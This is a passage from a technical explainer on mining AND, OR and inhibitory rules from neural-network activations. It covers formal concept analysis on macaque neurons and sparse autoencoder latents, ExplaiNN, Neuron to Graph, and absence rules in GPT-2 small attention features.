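*Interpreting the Neural Code with Formal Concept Analysis* (Endres and Földiák, 2008), an early test of concept lattices on neural activity, used recordings of single neurons in a macaque monkey, from a visual area where some cells respond to faces. The full set of 1,704 images included heads, bodies, animals, fruit, landscapes and cartoons. Each image stayed on the screen for 55 milliseconds, with no gap before the next. No neuron had data for all of the images, so Endres and Földiák chose two groups in which every neuron had data for every image. One had 364 images and 13 neurons, and the other had 600 images and 12 neurons.

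Turning these recordings into ones and zeros was harder than thresholding a latent. The images came so fast that a neuron's responses to successive images overlapped, and it wasn't obvious which electrical spikes to count. Endres and Földiák used Bayesian thresholding, which considers many counting windows and many cut-offs between weak and strong responses. It weights each choice by how well the result predicts which image was on the screen, then averages over them all. An entry is 1 if the probability of a strong response is above 0.5. They kept a neuron only if the probability that its responses carried no information about the images was at most one in a million.

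In the lattice for the first group, the most general face concepts had three neurons in their intents and introduced human and cartoon faces. The more specific ones below them had up to seven neurons and introduced mostly single monkey faces. Endres and Földiák suggest that the monkey's brain represents other monkeys in more detail than it represents people. Endres, Földiák and Priss report the same pattern in *An Application of Formal Concept Analysis to Neural Decoding*, using another selection from the recordings with 310 images and 16 neurons.

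The lattice for the second group had one branch of face concepts and another whose images mostly looked "roundish". One concept lay below both branches and contained images with both properties. Ordinary hierarchical clustering would have missed this relation because it builds a tree, in which each group has only one parent.

To test whether the labels were meaningful, Endres and Földiák randomly reassigned the images to the recorded responses, which keeps the shape of the lattice but mixes up the images in each extent. An observer who did not know about the shuffling could no longer label the concepts. This makes it unlikely that people would find a label for any arbitrary set of images, but Endres and Földiák call the test preliminary and give no score for it. Raising the probability threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 preserved the structures described above, although some images moved to more general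 concepts. Endres and Földiák would also like to repeat the analysis on simultaneously recorded neurons to find out whether the brain uses these combinations.

In *Conceptual Views of Neural Networks*, Hirth and Hanika (2022) built similar tables from the last hidden layer of image classifiers, giving each neuron one item for "on" and one for "off". The "off" items can be very important. In the constructed log, for example, adding a column for "no river" would make {A, B, ¬D} → T an exact implication.

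Whether they work depends on the network. Hirth and Hanika tested how often a simple classifier that used only the on/off table agreed with the original network. For networks trained on photographs of fruit, with neurons that take both positive and negative values, agreement averaged 94% to 98%. For four networks with ReLU neurons, which never go below zero, it ranged from 0% to 55%. They attribute the lower agreement to the difficulty of defining a meaningful "off" for ReLU neurons.

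The "off" items also enlarged the lattices. With only 16 neurons, the lattices for the five fruit classifiers each had between 126,000 and 134,000 concepts. Without "off" items, they each had between 5,200 and 6,600, which is still far too many to read one by one.

### What an AND of latents can pick out

Zhang and colleagues applied formal concept analysis to sparse autoencoders. Their starting point is the Galois connection, a basic property of the two derivation maps:

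R ⊆ X′ exactly when X ⊆ R′

Both sides mean that every latent in X fires on every input in R. Adding latents therefore never enlarges the set of inputs on which they all fire, and adding inputs never enlarges the set of latents that fire on all of them.

This gives a test of whether an AND of the available latents can pick out exactly a given set of inputs. The test is to find all the latents that fire on every input in the set, then all the inputs on which those latents fire together. These inputs form the closure of the set, which is the smallest set containing it that any AND of the latents can pick out. If the closure includes extra inputs, no AND of the available latents can exclude any of them without also losing part of the original set.

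The same test works for a target feature. In the constructed log, with the T column set aside, the 100 rows where T fires have no word in common. Their closure is therefore the entire log, and no single AND of words can be the trigger condition. The 60 active rows with "bank" and "interest" share those two words, but their closure has 80 rows because it includes the passages that also contain "river".

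Closure depends on which latents are in the dictionary. Zhang and colleagues also asked which sets a suitable dictionary could express. Before any rounding to 0 or 1, an input is a point x in the space of the model's activations. A ReLU latent fires when w·x + b > 0, so it fires for inputs on one side of a flat boundary. The inputs that make several latents fire together form a convex region, which has flat sides and no dents or holes. The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex region that contains it.

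Zhang and colleagues prove one condition for single latents and another for combinations:

- One ReLU latent can separate a target set from all other inputs exactly when the convex hull of the target does not meet the convex hull of the others.
- An AND of finitely many ReLU latents can do so exactly when the convex hull of the target contains none of the other inputs.

(In both conditions, points that the non-target side approaches arbitrarily closely count as part of that side.)

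In outline, the proof of the second condition is that latents that all fire on the target also fire on everything in its convex hull, so they can never exclude an unwanted input inside the hull. If an unwanted input is outside the hull, a flat boundary can always separate it from the hull, and finitely many such boundaries can exclude all of these inputs.

A single latent can't isolate a cluster surrounded by other clusters, but an AND of several latents can. In an experiment with artificial two-dimensional data, the best single ReLU latent reached an F1 of 0.405 for a surrounded cluster, and an AND of seven reached 0.887. Picking out a ring around a central cluster requires an OR, because any AND of latents that covers the whole ring also covers its centre. Negating individual latents doesn't help, since the inputs on which a ReLU latent is off also lie on one side of a flat boundary.

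These results show which latents could exist, but training may not produce them. They also don't cover Top-K autoencoders, which keep only the k largest latent activations, so the region where one latent fires can be non-convex.

### First letters in Gemma 2 2B

To see what trained latents do, Zhang and colleagues tested 36 autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 2B, half ReLU and half Top-K. Each had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, with an average of 18 to 694 active per token. The inputs were the 168,964 tokens in the model's vocabulary that consist only of English letters, apart from an optional leading space. The human concepts were simple, such as "starts with b". A linear probe could predict a token's first letter from the same layer with 95.8% accuracy, so the layer contained information about first letters that the autoencoders could represent.

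Exact concepts were nearly useless on these logs. A latent belongs to the exact intent of a human concept only if it fires on every token of that concept, and few latents do. In 96% of the pairs where one human concept contained the other, the larger concept had no usable latent.

Zhang and colleagues then relaxed the requirement, so that a latent had to fire on only 70% of a letter's tokens. Intersecting all the latents that met it also failed, because each latent missed different tokens and the losses accumulated. The intersection contained less than 70% of the letter's tokens in 99% of cases for ReLU autoencoders and 84% for Top-K. A latent can miss a token for several reasons, including absorption, in which a more specific latent fires in its place.

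Instead, the researchers took the latents that cover at least 70% of a letter's tokens and matched the letter with the one that fires on the fewest tokens. They also counted one set as lying inside another if at least 70% of it did. This works better on real activations, but the guarantees of a lattice no longer apply. For example, 70% of one set can lie inside a second, and 70% of the second inside a third, even when the first and third have nothing in common.

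Even with this relaxed definition, only 5% of the 936 autoencoder-letter pairs were a good match, meaning that at least 70% of the latent's tokens began with the letter. Choosing the latent with the best F1 for each letter also gave 5%, so the selection rule does not explain the low rate. In 55% of pairs, the latent covered the letter and no other whole letter, but it also fired on many extra tokens. For example, one latent for "b" also fires on "getBean" and "listBox". Across letters, the latent was much more likely to fire on tokens with the letter in second place than on tokens without it in either of the first two places. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these latents represent roughly "the letter near the start".

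A standard test of feature descriptions would have hidden the mismatch. The researchers showed a language model tokens from inside and outside each latent's set and asked it for a short rule. A rule for "b" scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 on the whole vocabulary was 0.55. The held-out sample contained fixed numbers of tokens from each group, so tokens the rule should reject were much rarer in the sample than in the vocabulary.

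Suppose a rule accepts 90% of the tokens that activate a latent and 5% of the rest. In a sample with equal numbers of both, 95% of the accepted tokens activate the latent. If the rest outnumber the active tokens by 20 to 1, the figure falls to 47%. A mined rule's confidence will likewise be too high if it is computed on a balanced sample instead of the full log.

### Hierarchies and new combinations

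Human concepts often nest. Every token that starts with "st" also starts with "s", and every weekday is a time word. Zhang and colleagues checked 1,614 nested pairs in each of the 36 autoencoders, or 58,104 cases. The smaller concept's latent lay strictly inside the larger one's in only 0.8% of them.

| Outcome for a nested pair | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Both concepts share one latent, or their latents cover each other | 39% |
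| The larger concept has no usable latent | 30% |
| Neither latent lies inside the other | 29% |
| The smaller concept's latent lies strictly inside | 0.8% |
| The order is reversed | 0.4% |

The cause of the 29% without nesting is known. Tokens that start with "tw" activate the latent for "t" and often the one for "w", since both mean something like "the letter near the start". In one autoencoder the "w" latent fires on fewer tokens, so it is matched to "tw", which puts "tw" under "w" instead of "t". A lattice can put "tw" under both letters, while a tree allows only one parent. Random subsets of a letter's tokens failed to nest in only 1.4% of cases, compared with 27% for two-letter prefixes, so the method alone doesn't produce this result.

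Matching each prefix to the latent with the best F1 gives much less information. It finds a small latent that covers about 15% of the prefix and is unrelated to the first letter's latent in 78% to 89% of cases. The hierarchy then seems to disappear, and there is no way to tell two concepts that share a latent from two whose latents lie in different places. In these experiments, this is the lattice's clearest advantage over a list of best matches.

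The autoencoders' latents also formed hierarchies. For each latent, Zhang and colleagues found the smallest other latent that fired on at least 70% of its tokens. When that larger latent, its parent, fired on under 1% of all tokens, 70% of the 40 pairs tested were real cases of a kind and its category, such as latents for Reuters and CNN under one for news media. When the parent fired on over 10% of tokens, only 3% were, and 87% of latents with a parent had one that broad. Most inclusions in a log of this kind therefore reflect only that some latents fire very often.

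The result most relevant to trigger conditions is that a language model could more often describe when two latents fired together than when one fired without the other. The researchers took 120 pairs of latents that fired together at least five times as often as chance would predict. They asked the language model for a rule describing the tokens on which both latents fired (the intersection), and for rules describing the tokens on which only one fired (the differences). The rule for the intersection had an F1 above 0.7 in 31% of pairs, compared with 1% to 4% for the differences.

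Some of the 37 well-described intersections were predictable. For example, a latent for ancient peoples and places and a latent for outdated things overlap on words such as "ancient" and "fossil". Seven were more surprising. In one, a latent for forms of "add" and a latent for verbs of sorting and arranging overlap on verbs for adding, inserting and deleting, and the rule for this set had an F1 of 0.94. Almost none of the intersections matched an existing latent, so a researcher who read only the descriptions of single latents would have missed them. But latents that fire together don't always share a meaning. Six of the 120 intersections had no describable pattern, including one whose latents fired together 18 times as often as expected by chance.

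The low figure for differences is discouraging for rules of the form "this latent and not that one". However, the researchers chose the pairs because they often fired together, and had no reason to think either latent suppressed anything. Removing the overlap usually left a set of less typical tokens from each latent.

These experiments also had no target feature. A rule that describes an intersection shows that people can interpret the combination, but not that the model uses it. To look for a use, a researcher could add a latent from a later layer as an extra column, like T in the constructed log, and check how often it fires when both earlier latents do.

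## Disjunctions: features with several separate triggers

A single AND can't describe a feature that fires for two separate reasons. In the constructed log, no conjunction of words covers more than 60 of T's 100 firings. Covering all 100 requires an OR, and the pruning that makes conjunctions quick to find doesn't work for ORs.

### Why OR is harder to mine than AND

Apriori can prune because adding an item to an AND never raises its support. Zaki, Ramakrishnan and Zhao explain in *Mining Frequent Boolean Expressions* that the rows of an OR are the union of its items' rows, so adding an alternative never lowers its support. A rare OR may become common when it gains an alternative, so a minimum support can't rule out its extensions. High recall is easy to get, because an OR of enough items covers almost anything.

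| OR | Rows where it holds | Share of T's firings covered | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| C ("mortgage") | 40 | 40% | 100% |
| A ∨ C | 220 | 100% | 45% |
| A ∨ B ∨ C | 320 | 100% | 31% |
| A ∨ B ∨ C ∨ D | 400 | 100% | 25% |

"Bank or mortgage" already covers every firing, and each further word adds only errors.

Zaki and colleagues therefore add a maximum support. Once an OR exceeds this limit, every longer OR that contains it does too, so pruning works again. A row fails "bank or interest" exactly when it lacks both words, so mining ORs with a maximum support is the same as using Apriori to mine ANDs in a table with the zeros and ones swapped. The limit helps little with sparse autoencoders. If each latent is active on 0.1% of tokens, an OR of 50 latents covers at most 5% of tokens, so a maximum support of 5% wouldn't exclude any OR of that length.

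In a full DNF, lengthening one of the ANDs loses rows and adding another AND gains them, so neither limit can prune the formula as a whole. The search space for n items also contains 2^(2^n) different on/off functions, which is 65,536 for the four words in the constructed log and more than 10^308 for ten words.

### Covering the target's firings

Having a single target makes the task easier. A miner can find the conjunctions first and then choose a few precise ones that together cover the target's firings. The usual method is greedy:

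1. List the itemsets that are frequent among the rows where the target fires, and keep those whose confidence in the full log reaches a chosen minimum.
2. Choose the conjunction that covers the most firings not yet covered. In a tie, take the one with higher confidence.
3. Set those firings aside and repeat step 2, until no firings are left or the best remaining conjunction covers too few to be worth a longer formula.

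Nobody knows a fast way to find the shortest cover in every case, but there is a limit to how much longer the greedy cover can be. When it must cover all of 100 firings from a fixed list of conjunctions, it uses at most about five times as many conjunctions as the shortest cover.

In the constructed log, "bank" and "interest" each have a confidence of 33%, below the 70% minimum. Together they reach 75%, and "mortgage" alone reaches 100%. The greedy procedure selects "bank" ∧ "interest" first because the pair covers 60 firings, then "mortgage" for the other 40. The resulting rule, ("bank" ∧ "interest") ∨ "mortgage", holds in 80 + 40 = 120 rows. Its recall is 100% and its precision is 100/120, or 83%. All 20 false positives are passages that also contain "river".

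A minimum confidence of 80% would have removed {A, B} and left only "mortgage", with 40% recall. A strict threshold can therefore discard a real trigger because of an exception that a NOT condition could exclude.

The concept lattice gives the same two alternatives. The concepts directly below {T} are {A, B, T}, with 60 rows, and {C, T}, with 40, and removing T from each leaves the two conjunctions. In any log, the concepts directly below the target's together cover every firing, except rows whose only items are those shared by all firings. These concepts alone don't give a conjunction's precision, which requires comparing the 60 rows of {A, B, T} with the 80 rows of {A, B}. A noisy log may also have thousands of concepts directly below the target's, many of them nearly identical, so someone still has to choose a cover.

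### ExplaiNN and k-of-n rules

*What's in the Box?* (Fischer, Oláh and Vreeken, 2021) introduced ExplaiNN, a miner that can find ORs as well as ANDs in activation logs. Each row of the log is an image, and each column is a neuron from one of two layers, recorded as on or off. A rule X → Y links a set of neurons in one layer (the head, X) to a set in the other (the tail, Y).

The head of a k-of-n rule holds if at least k of its n items are on. With k = 1 it is an OR, and with k = n it is an AND. Values in between give a tolerant AND, such as "any four of these five", which still holds when one activation is missing. The tail has a similar threshold. A k-of-n rule can be much shorter than the equivalent DNF, which needs 20 conjunctions to express "any three of these six". But the rule treats all its items alike, so no single head over A, B and C can express (A ∧ B) ∨ C. With k = 1 it accepts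 A alone, and with k = 2 or 3 it rejects C alone.

ExplaiNN scores a set of rules by minimum description length. Galbrun (2022), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining*, gives the standard form: the best model M of data D is the one that minimises

L(M) + L(D | M)

L(M) is the number of bits needed to write down the model, which penalises complicated models. L(D | M) is the number of bits needed to write down the data with the model's help, which penalises poor fit. The length is only a score, and nobody sends or stores the data this way.

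Without any rules, writing down the T column in the constructed log means specifying which 100 of the 1,000 rows are on. This takes log₂ C(1000, 100), or about 464 bits, where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r rows from n. A rule reduces the choice. If a reader already knows where the head holds, the writer only has to specify which of those rows also have T and list any firings that the rules missed.

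| Rules for T | Bits for the T column |
|---|---|
| none | 464 |
| C → T | 323 |
| (A or B or C) → T | 282 |
| (A or C) → T | 214 |
| (A and B) → T, C → T | 62 |

The last pair of rules takes about 30 bits to write down, so it easily has the best total. The broad ORs cover every firing, but they save less because T is off in so many of their rows. The paper's supplement, *Exploring the Inner Life of Neural Networks with Robust Rules*, includes a similar example in which one rule shortens a table of 100 rows and four items from 376 bits to 284.

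Searching for rules is hard because the score doesn't change in a regular way as rules grow, so ExplaiNN can't discard whole families of candidates and relies on shortcuts. For each tail neuron, it lists the head neurons that individually predict it with confidence above a threshold, in descending order. It then tries the first neuron on the list as a head, then the first two, and so on, testing every possible k each time, and keeps the rule that saves the most bits. Finally, it merges rules with similar heads as long as merging saves more bits.

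Fischer and colleagues tested ExplaiNN on artificial tables of 10,000 rows with 10 to 500 planted rules. Each rule had up to five items on either side and a confidence between 50% and 100%. With OR heads and 0.1% of entries flipped at random, ExplaiNN recovered the exact rules with high precision and recall and returned no redundant ones. With 100 rules whose head items occurred together, it still did well when 10% of all entries were flipped, which gave the table more noise than signal.

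### From labels back to neurons

In the experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the heads were the network's output labels and the tails were neurons in the last hidden layer. Each image has only one label, so an AND of two labels is never true, and any rule about what several classes share needs an OR.

One rule linked seven dog breeds, including the pug and the Pekinese, to five neurons. When Fischer and colleagues generated an image to activate all five neurons, it showed the kind of face these breeds share. Images generated for each neuron alone were hard to interpret. The label "Great Dane" appeared in three rules, each with a different group of neurons for a different fur colour and pattern.

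We have to be careful about reading these rules as triggers, because they run from the label to the neurons. The confidence of "pug → these neurons" is how often the neurons are active when the network outputs "pug". A trigger condition for "pug" needs the reverse, how often the network outputs "pug" when the neurons are active. In the constructed log, T → {A, B} has 60% confidence and {A, B} → T has 75%. The gap can be much larger. If a neuron is active on every image, the rule from any label to that neuron has 100% confidence, even though the neuron triggers none of the labels. The three groups for the Great Dane may be three alternative triggers, but confirming that would require checking how often the label follows each group.

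A weight-removal test provides some of the missing evidence. For each class, Fischer and colleagues set to zero the weights into its output from all the neurons that the rules linked to it, then compared this with removing the same number of that output's weights at random. In every class, removing the chosen weights reduced accuracy much more, usually to zero, and the network often answered with a related class, such as "dumbbell" for a barbell. The outputs therefore depend on these neurons, but the test removed the weights from all of a class's neurons together, so it can't show whether one group of neurons would have been enough by itself.

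On ordinary hardware, ExplaiNN took minutes for networks trained on handwritten digits and flowers, and up to six hours for ImageNet. It returned between a few hundred and 3,000 rules. In the worst case, the time for its first search step grows with the cube of the number of head neurons. Fischer and colleagues report that it handles several thousand neurons. They left language models to future work.

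In principle, one could reverse the layers, with earlier features in the head and the target as the tail, but the search proposes only one rule per tail neuron. On the constructed log, with a confidence threshold below 33%, it would list "mortgage" first, then "bank" and "interest" in either order. The best head it could build from the start of that list is "mortgage" OR whichever of the other two comes second, which takes 214 bits and has 45% precision. It would never try the pair of rules that takes 62 bits. The one-rule limit matters less for finding what several classes share, which was the purpose of the experiments, but a search for the full condition of one feature would need to allow several rules for the same tail.

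### Neuron to Graph: an OR of token sequences

Neuron to Graph, by Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), looks for alternatives in the text itself. Its targets were the 18,432 neurons of a six-layer language model, of a type designed to have fewer neurons with mixed meanings. For each neuron, the method starts from ten passages that activate it strongly and does the following:

1. It finds the token with the highest activation and keeps just enough of the preceding text to produce at least half that activation.
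2. It replaces each remaining token with padding to see how much the activation drops, and marks the tokens that matter.
3. It uses a second language model to suggest substitutes for those tokens, and keeps the ones that still activate the neuron strongly.
4. It stores each surviving sequence as a path in a tree, with a wildcard wherever the exact token doesn't matter.

Each path is an AND of tokens at particular positions, and the neuron's description is the OR of all its paths. In one simple example, the neuron fires on "except" when any of several listed tokens precedes it. The method edits the text and reruns the model instead of mining a fixed log, so it doesn't keep a token merely because it often appears near the important ones.

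Foote and colleagues tested the descriptions on ten other passages per neuron, counting a neuron as firing when its activation exceeded half its maximum. They compared the descriptions with two simpler ORs. The first lists every token that activated the neuron in training, regardless of context, and the second also requires the five preceding tokens to match.

| Layer | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1, tokens only | F1, with five-token context |
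|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

In layer 0, the simpler methods are each weak on one measure. The token list has 89% recall but 45% precision, and the list with context has 97% precision but 13% recall. Neuron to Graph does better because it includes only as much context as each alternative needs. It still does much worse in later layers, where neurons respond to more abstract concepts that many different words can express. Precision would probably be lower on ordinary text, since every test passage was among those that activated the neuron most strongly. Processing all the neurons took about 48 hours on one modest GPU, or roughly nine seconds per neuron.

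Neuron to Graph also works on sparse autoencoders, with mixed results. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports one latent whose description had 97% precision and 56% recall, and another whose description had 6% precision and 5% recall. It concludes that the method takes little compute but captures only very simple patterns.

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, used a different kind of OR to describe attention features in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so each alternative is a pair of features with any amount of text between them, such as "If" followed later by "then". They ranked the pairs using the model's weights, in some versions with a small sample of text. About 100 pairs were enough to describe most features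 well, though features in later layers needed more and still scored lower. They used a balanced test set, so precision in a full log would be lower. A formula with 100 alternatives also explains little unless the alternatives have something in common.

### Learning the whole formula at once

Greedy covering never revises its early choices. *Optimizing Sparse Boolean Rule Networks using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* uses a solver to optimise the whole DNF at once, minimising the number of misclassified rows plus a penalty for each item in the formula. On the constructed log, with the paper's setting, the penalty for one item is smaller than the penalty for one misclassified row. Adding "and not river" corrects 20 rows, so the planted formula has the lowest total.

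Across nine standard datasets with 17 to 116 on/off columns, the solver's formulas averaged 99.0% accuracy, compared with 94.3% for RIPPER, a widely used greedy learner. On a larger table with 48,000 rows and 130 columns, the solver reached only 80.3% accuracy after two hours from scratch, or 85.2% when it started from RIPPER's answer. A single autoencoder layer can have 16,384 columns, so a researcher would first have to cut the log down to a few hundred. Choosing those columns by how well each predicts the target on its own could discard columns that matter only in combination.

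*TT-SPARSE* (Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin, 2026) uses gradient-based training instead of exact optimisation. It trains a network in which each node chooses a few inputs, adds them up with weights and fires if the total is above zero. After training, it lists every on/off combination of a node's inputs and converts the resulting table into an exact DNF. One such node could represent the planted formula, since a weighted sum can produce it, but an OR of two unrelated pairs, (A ∧ B) ∨ (C ∧ D), would need more than one. Soegeng and colleagues, who are affiliated with a company that uses the method commercially, report that it is more accurate than other rule learners at a given formula length on 28 datasets, none of which came from inside a neural network.

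Either learner could use a model's feature as its target, and a simpler learner already has. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, studied a transformer (the type of network behind language models) that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree on 320 input variables describing the contents of every square, the last move and the pieces it flipped. The neuron's formula is the OR of the tree's paths that end in high activation.

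The trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. They outperformed both RIPPER and a sparse weighted sum. When Singh and colleagues replaced the well-described neurons with the trees' predictions, the network still chose legal moves accurately. Switching off the neurons whose formulas matched a pattern reduced the probability of moves made legal by that pattern about twice as much as the probability of moves made legal by a different pattern. The effect was incomplete, so other parts of the network must contribute.

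This is good evidence that a transformer's neurons can have short DNF conditions. But Othello has a complete, known list of relevant items, and no such list exists for a language model. The trees also had at most four levels, so they could miss an AND of five items.

### One concept, several triggers or a mixture

An OR recovered from a log may mean that the model treats different triggers as equivalent, that the feature mixes unrelated meanings, or that the feature responds to one general concept and each alternative in the formula is an instance of it.

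New examples can show whether T responds to lending in general. If it does, it should also fire on passages about overdrafts or student loans, although neither appears in the formula. If it stays off, the two known alternatives are more likely to be the whole condition. The formula's length is also a clue, because it keeps gaining alternatives as the log grows if T responds to a general concept, but should stop at two if T is a true OR of two triggers.

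A feature for a general concept may be an OR of more specific features. Foote and colleagues found a neuron in layer 4 that fires when Python code imports any of several common packages. They suggest such a neuron could combine earlier neurons that each detect one package. Testing it on a package that was rare in the training data would help show whether it responds only to particular packages or to package imports more generally.

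Mixtures are easiest to see when the alternatives are unrelated. The graph for one neuron had three disconnected parts: a Dutch phrase, variations on the English "a fun, over the top", and a Swedish phrase. But disconnected parts don't prove a mixture. The trigger "mortgage" shares no words with the paired trigger "bank" and "interest", yet both are about lending. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) compares meanings instead of tokens. It allows a feature to have several descriptions in ordinary language and scores how polysemantic the feature is.

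A mixture may also come from the autoencoder. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) applied Neuron to Graph to latents that represent whole steps in a solution. When the researchers reduced the activation allowed per step from 10 to 3, the average F1 of the descriptions fell from 79% to 53% on school mathematics and from 76% to 37% on code. They attribute the drop to unrelated concepts being forced into the same latent. If a target's alternatives look unrelated, it is worth repeating the analysis with a less restrictive autoencoder before concluding that the model itself combines them.

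## Inhibitory conditions: finding what stops a feature

All 20 false positives of the rule ("bank" ∧ "interest") ∨ "mortgage" contain "river". "River" is an inhibitory condition, an item whose presence stops a feature from firing when it otherwise would have. Without that last requirement, most items unrelated to T would look inhibitory too, because T is off in 900 of the 1,000 rows and they will appear mainly in those rows.

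### Inhibition and never occurring together

"River" appears in 100 rows, and T is off in all of them. Most of those rows contain no evidence of inhibition.

| Trigger present | T on, without "river" | T on, with "river" |
|---|---|---|
| "bank" and "interest" | 60 of 60 rows | 0 of 20 rows |
| "mortgage" | 40 of 40 rows | no such rows |
| neither | 0 of 800 rows | 0 of 80 rows |

In 80 of the "river" rows, neither trigger is present, so T would have been off anyway. The evidence comes from the passages with both "bank" and "interest", where T always fires without "river" and never fires with it. For a trigger X and a possible inhibitor D, the contrast to measure is

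confidence(X ∧ ¬D → T) − confidence(X ∧ D → T)

which is 100 percentage points here. If the 20 informative rows were missing, "river" and T would still never occur together, but there would be no contrast to compute, and the shorter formula without "river" would fit the log perfectly. For the same reason, the log can't show whether "river" would also stop "mortgage" from switching T on.

In a real log, the fact that two features never fire together is little evidence that one inhibits the other. Suppose two unrelated latents are each active on 0.1% of tokens. In a log of 168,964 tokens, the size of the first-letter log described earlier, they would fire together by chance in 0.17 rows on average, and about 84% of such pairs would never fire together. A correlation over the whole log has a similar weakness, because it also counts rows where the target would not have fired anyway.

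### Negated copies, exceptions and negative rules

The simplest way to mine an inhibitory condition is to give every item a negated copy, a column that is 1 wherever the item is 0. With a column for "no river", an ordinary itemset miner can find the exact rule {A, B, ¬D} → T. But for each item, every row now contains either the item or its negation, so half of the entries are 1, however sparse the original table was. In an autoencoder layer with 16,384 latents, a row that had 10 to 20 ones now has 16,384.

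Apriori's pruning stops working when negated items are included, because ANDs of negated items are almost never rare. If each latent is active on 0.1% of tokens, any ten latents are all inactive on about 99% of tokens. Nearly all of the 134 million pairs of negated latents would pass a minimum support of 90%.

Methods that learn rules by training a network can avoid the extra columns. *A Logical-Rule Autoencoder for Interpretable Recommendations* (Pan, Wei and Zhu, 2026) describes a recommender whose rules are ANDs and ORs over the films or businesses a user has already rated or reviewed. Each rule has one weight between −1 and 1 for each item. A weight above 0.5 means the item must be present, a weight below −0.5 means it must be absent, and anything in between leaves the item out of the rule. The recommender ranked items slightly better than three standard ones on all three datasets. But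 a signed weight doesn't make absence any more informative. In the sparsest dataset, the average item is absent for 99.6% of users, so an OR that includes one negated item is true of nearly everyone. The experiments also don't isolate the effect of negation.

A cheaper approach is to find the positive rules first, then look for exceptions to them:

1. Keep conjunctions that cover many of the target's firings, even if their confidence is modest.
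2. Divide the rows where a conjunction holds into hits, where the target fires, and failures, where it doesn't.
3. Count how often each other item appears among the hits and among the failures.
4. If an item is common among the failures and rare among the hits, add its negation to the conjunction and recompute the confidence.

The pair "bank" and "interest" has 60 hits and 20 failures, and "river" appears in all of the failures and none of the hits. This search needs no negated columns, because an inhibitor appears in the failures as an ordinary 1. It also suits sparse logs, because if at most 20 latents are active on each token, 20 failures contain at most 400 ones to count.

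Exception search can miss a very common inhibitor, because the inhibitor may lower a trigger's confidence below the minimum, which removes the trigger before the search begins. The failures may also share only the absence of some item. If T also needed "loan", the failures would be the passages without it, and the miner should add "loan" as a positive item instead of adding a negated one.

A rule with an exception can be accurate but hard to put into words when its items are latents. Zhang and colleagues obtained descriptions of the tokens on which one latent fired without another, but these descriptions did no better than chance on held-out tokens. They matched 27% of the tokens they were supposed to describe and 34% to 41% of the tokens on which both latents fired.

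Some algorithms mine negative rules directly. Kingfisher (Hämäläinen, 2011) searches for both positive and negative dependencies, such as genetic factors that predispose people to a disease or prevent it. According to KDnuggets (2010), its rules have the form X → A or X → ¬A, where X is a set of items and A is a single item. The algorithm scores rules with a chi-squared test or with Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that chance alone would produce a dependency at least as strong. With either measure, a positive dependency between X and ¬A is the same as a negative one between X and A. Kingfisher also drops any rule that scores worse than a more general rule with the same consequence.

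On the constructed log, Fisher's test gives these results:

| Rule | Rows tested | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| D → ¬T | all 1,000 | 1 in 68,000 |
| D → ¬T | the 980 without "bank", "interest" and "river" together | 1 in 8,000 |
| {A, B, D} → ¬T | all 1,000 | 1 in 8 |
| D → ¬T | the 80 with "bank" and "interest" | 1 in 3.5 × 10¹⁸ |

Kingfisher would keep D → ¬T and drop {A, B, D} → ¬T as redundant, although the dropped rule describes the only rows in which "river" stops anything. It would find D → ¬T highly significant even without those rows, so a negative rule over the whole log is poor evidence of inhibition. The same test works much better when restricted to rows where a known trigger holds.

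### Absence rules in GPT-2 small

The best evidence that language-model features have inhibitory conditions comes from the model's weights. Friedman and colleagues, whose pairs of attention features appeared in the previous section, also looked for features that break up a pair. They trained a separate autoencoder with 2,048 latents on the output of every attention head in GPT-2 small. (A head is one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer.)

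An attention head gives each token up to the current one a share of its attention. The shares add up to 1, and the head's output is a weighted sum of what it reads from those tokens. Friedman and colleagues rewrite this in terms of features. If f_k(i) is the activation of input feature k at position i, then the target's activation at position t is

σ( Σᵢ a(t, i) Σₖ f_k(i) · value(k) )

where the attention share a(t, i) is proportional to

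exp( Σ_q Σₖ f_q(t) f_k(i) · attn(q, k) )

The value score, value(k), is how much feature k raises or lowers the target when the head attends to it. The attention score, attn(q, k), is how strongly a feature q at the current token draws attention to k. Both come from the weights and the features' directions, without running any text. They lead to three kinds of rule:

- A skip-gram rule needs a high attention score and a positive value score. For example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" could promote "English".
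- An absence rule involves another feature, k′, with a high attention score and a low value score. "Montreal" followed by "speaks" could suppress "English".
- A counting rule arises when features that promote the target compete with features that suppress it, so that the result depends on how many there are of each.

The inhibition in an absence rule comes largely from the fact that attention shares must add up to 1. In an invented example, a useful token has a weight of 7.4 before scaling, and ten other tokens have a weight of 1 each, so the useful token gets 42% of the attention. Adding a distracting token with a weight of 55 cuts that share to 10%. The target loses three quarters of its input even if the distractor's value score is zero.

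One first-layer feature fires on "com" after "://", at the end of web addresses. It fires on a CNBC address but not on a Twitter one. When the current token is "com", "twitter" has a higher attention score than "://" (0.097 against 0.079). Its value score is only −0.007, compared with 0.119 for "://", so it barely lowers the feature's value directly and inhibits it mainly by drawing attention away from "://". This kind of inhibition leaves the feature's raw value near zero instead of strongly negative. A near-zero value therefore doesn't rule out inhibition. Bolik and colleagues found such values for latents that an added adjective switched off.

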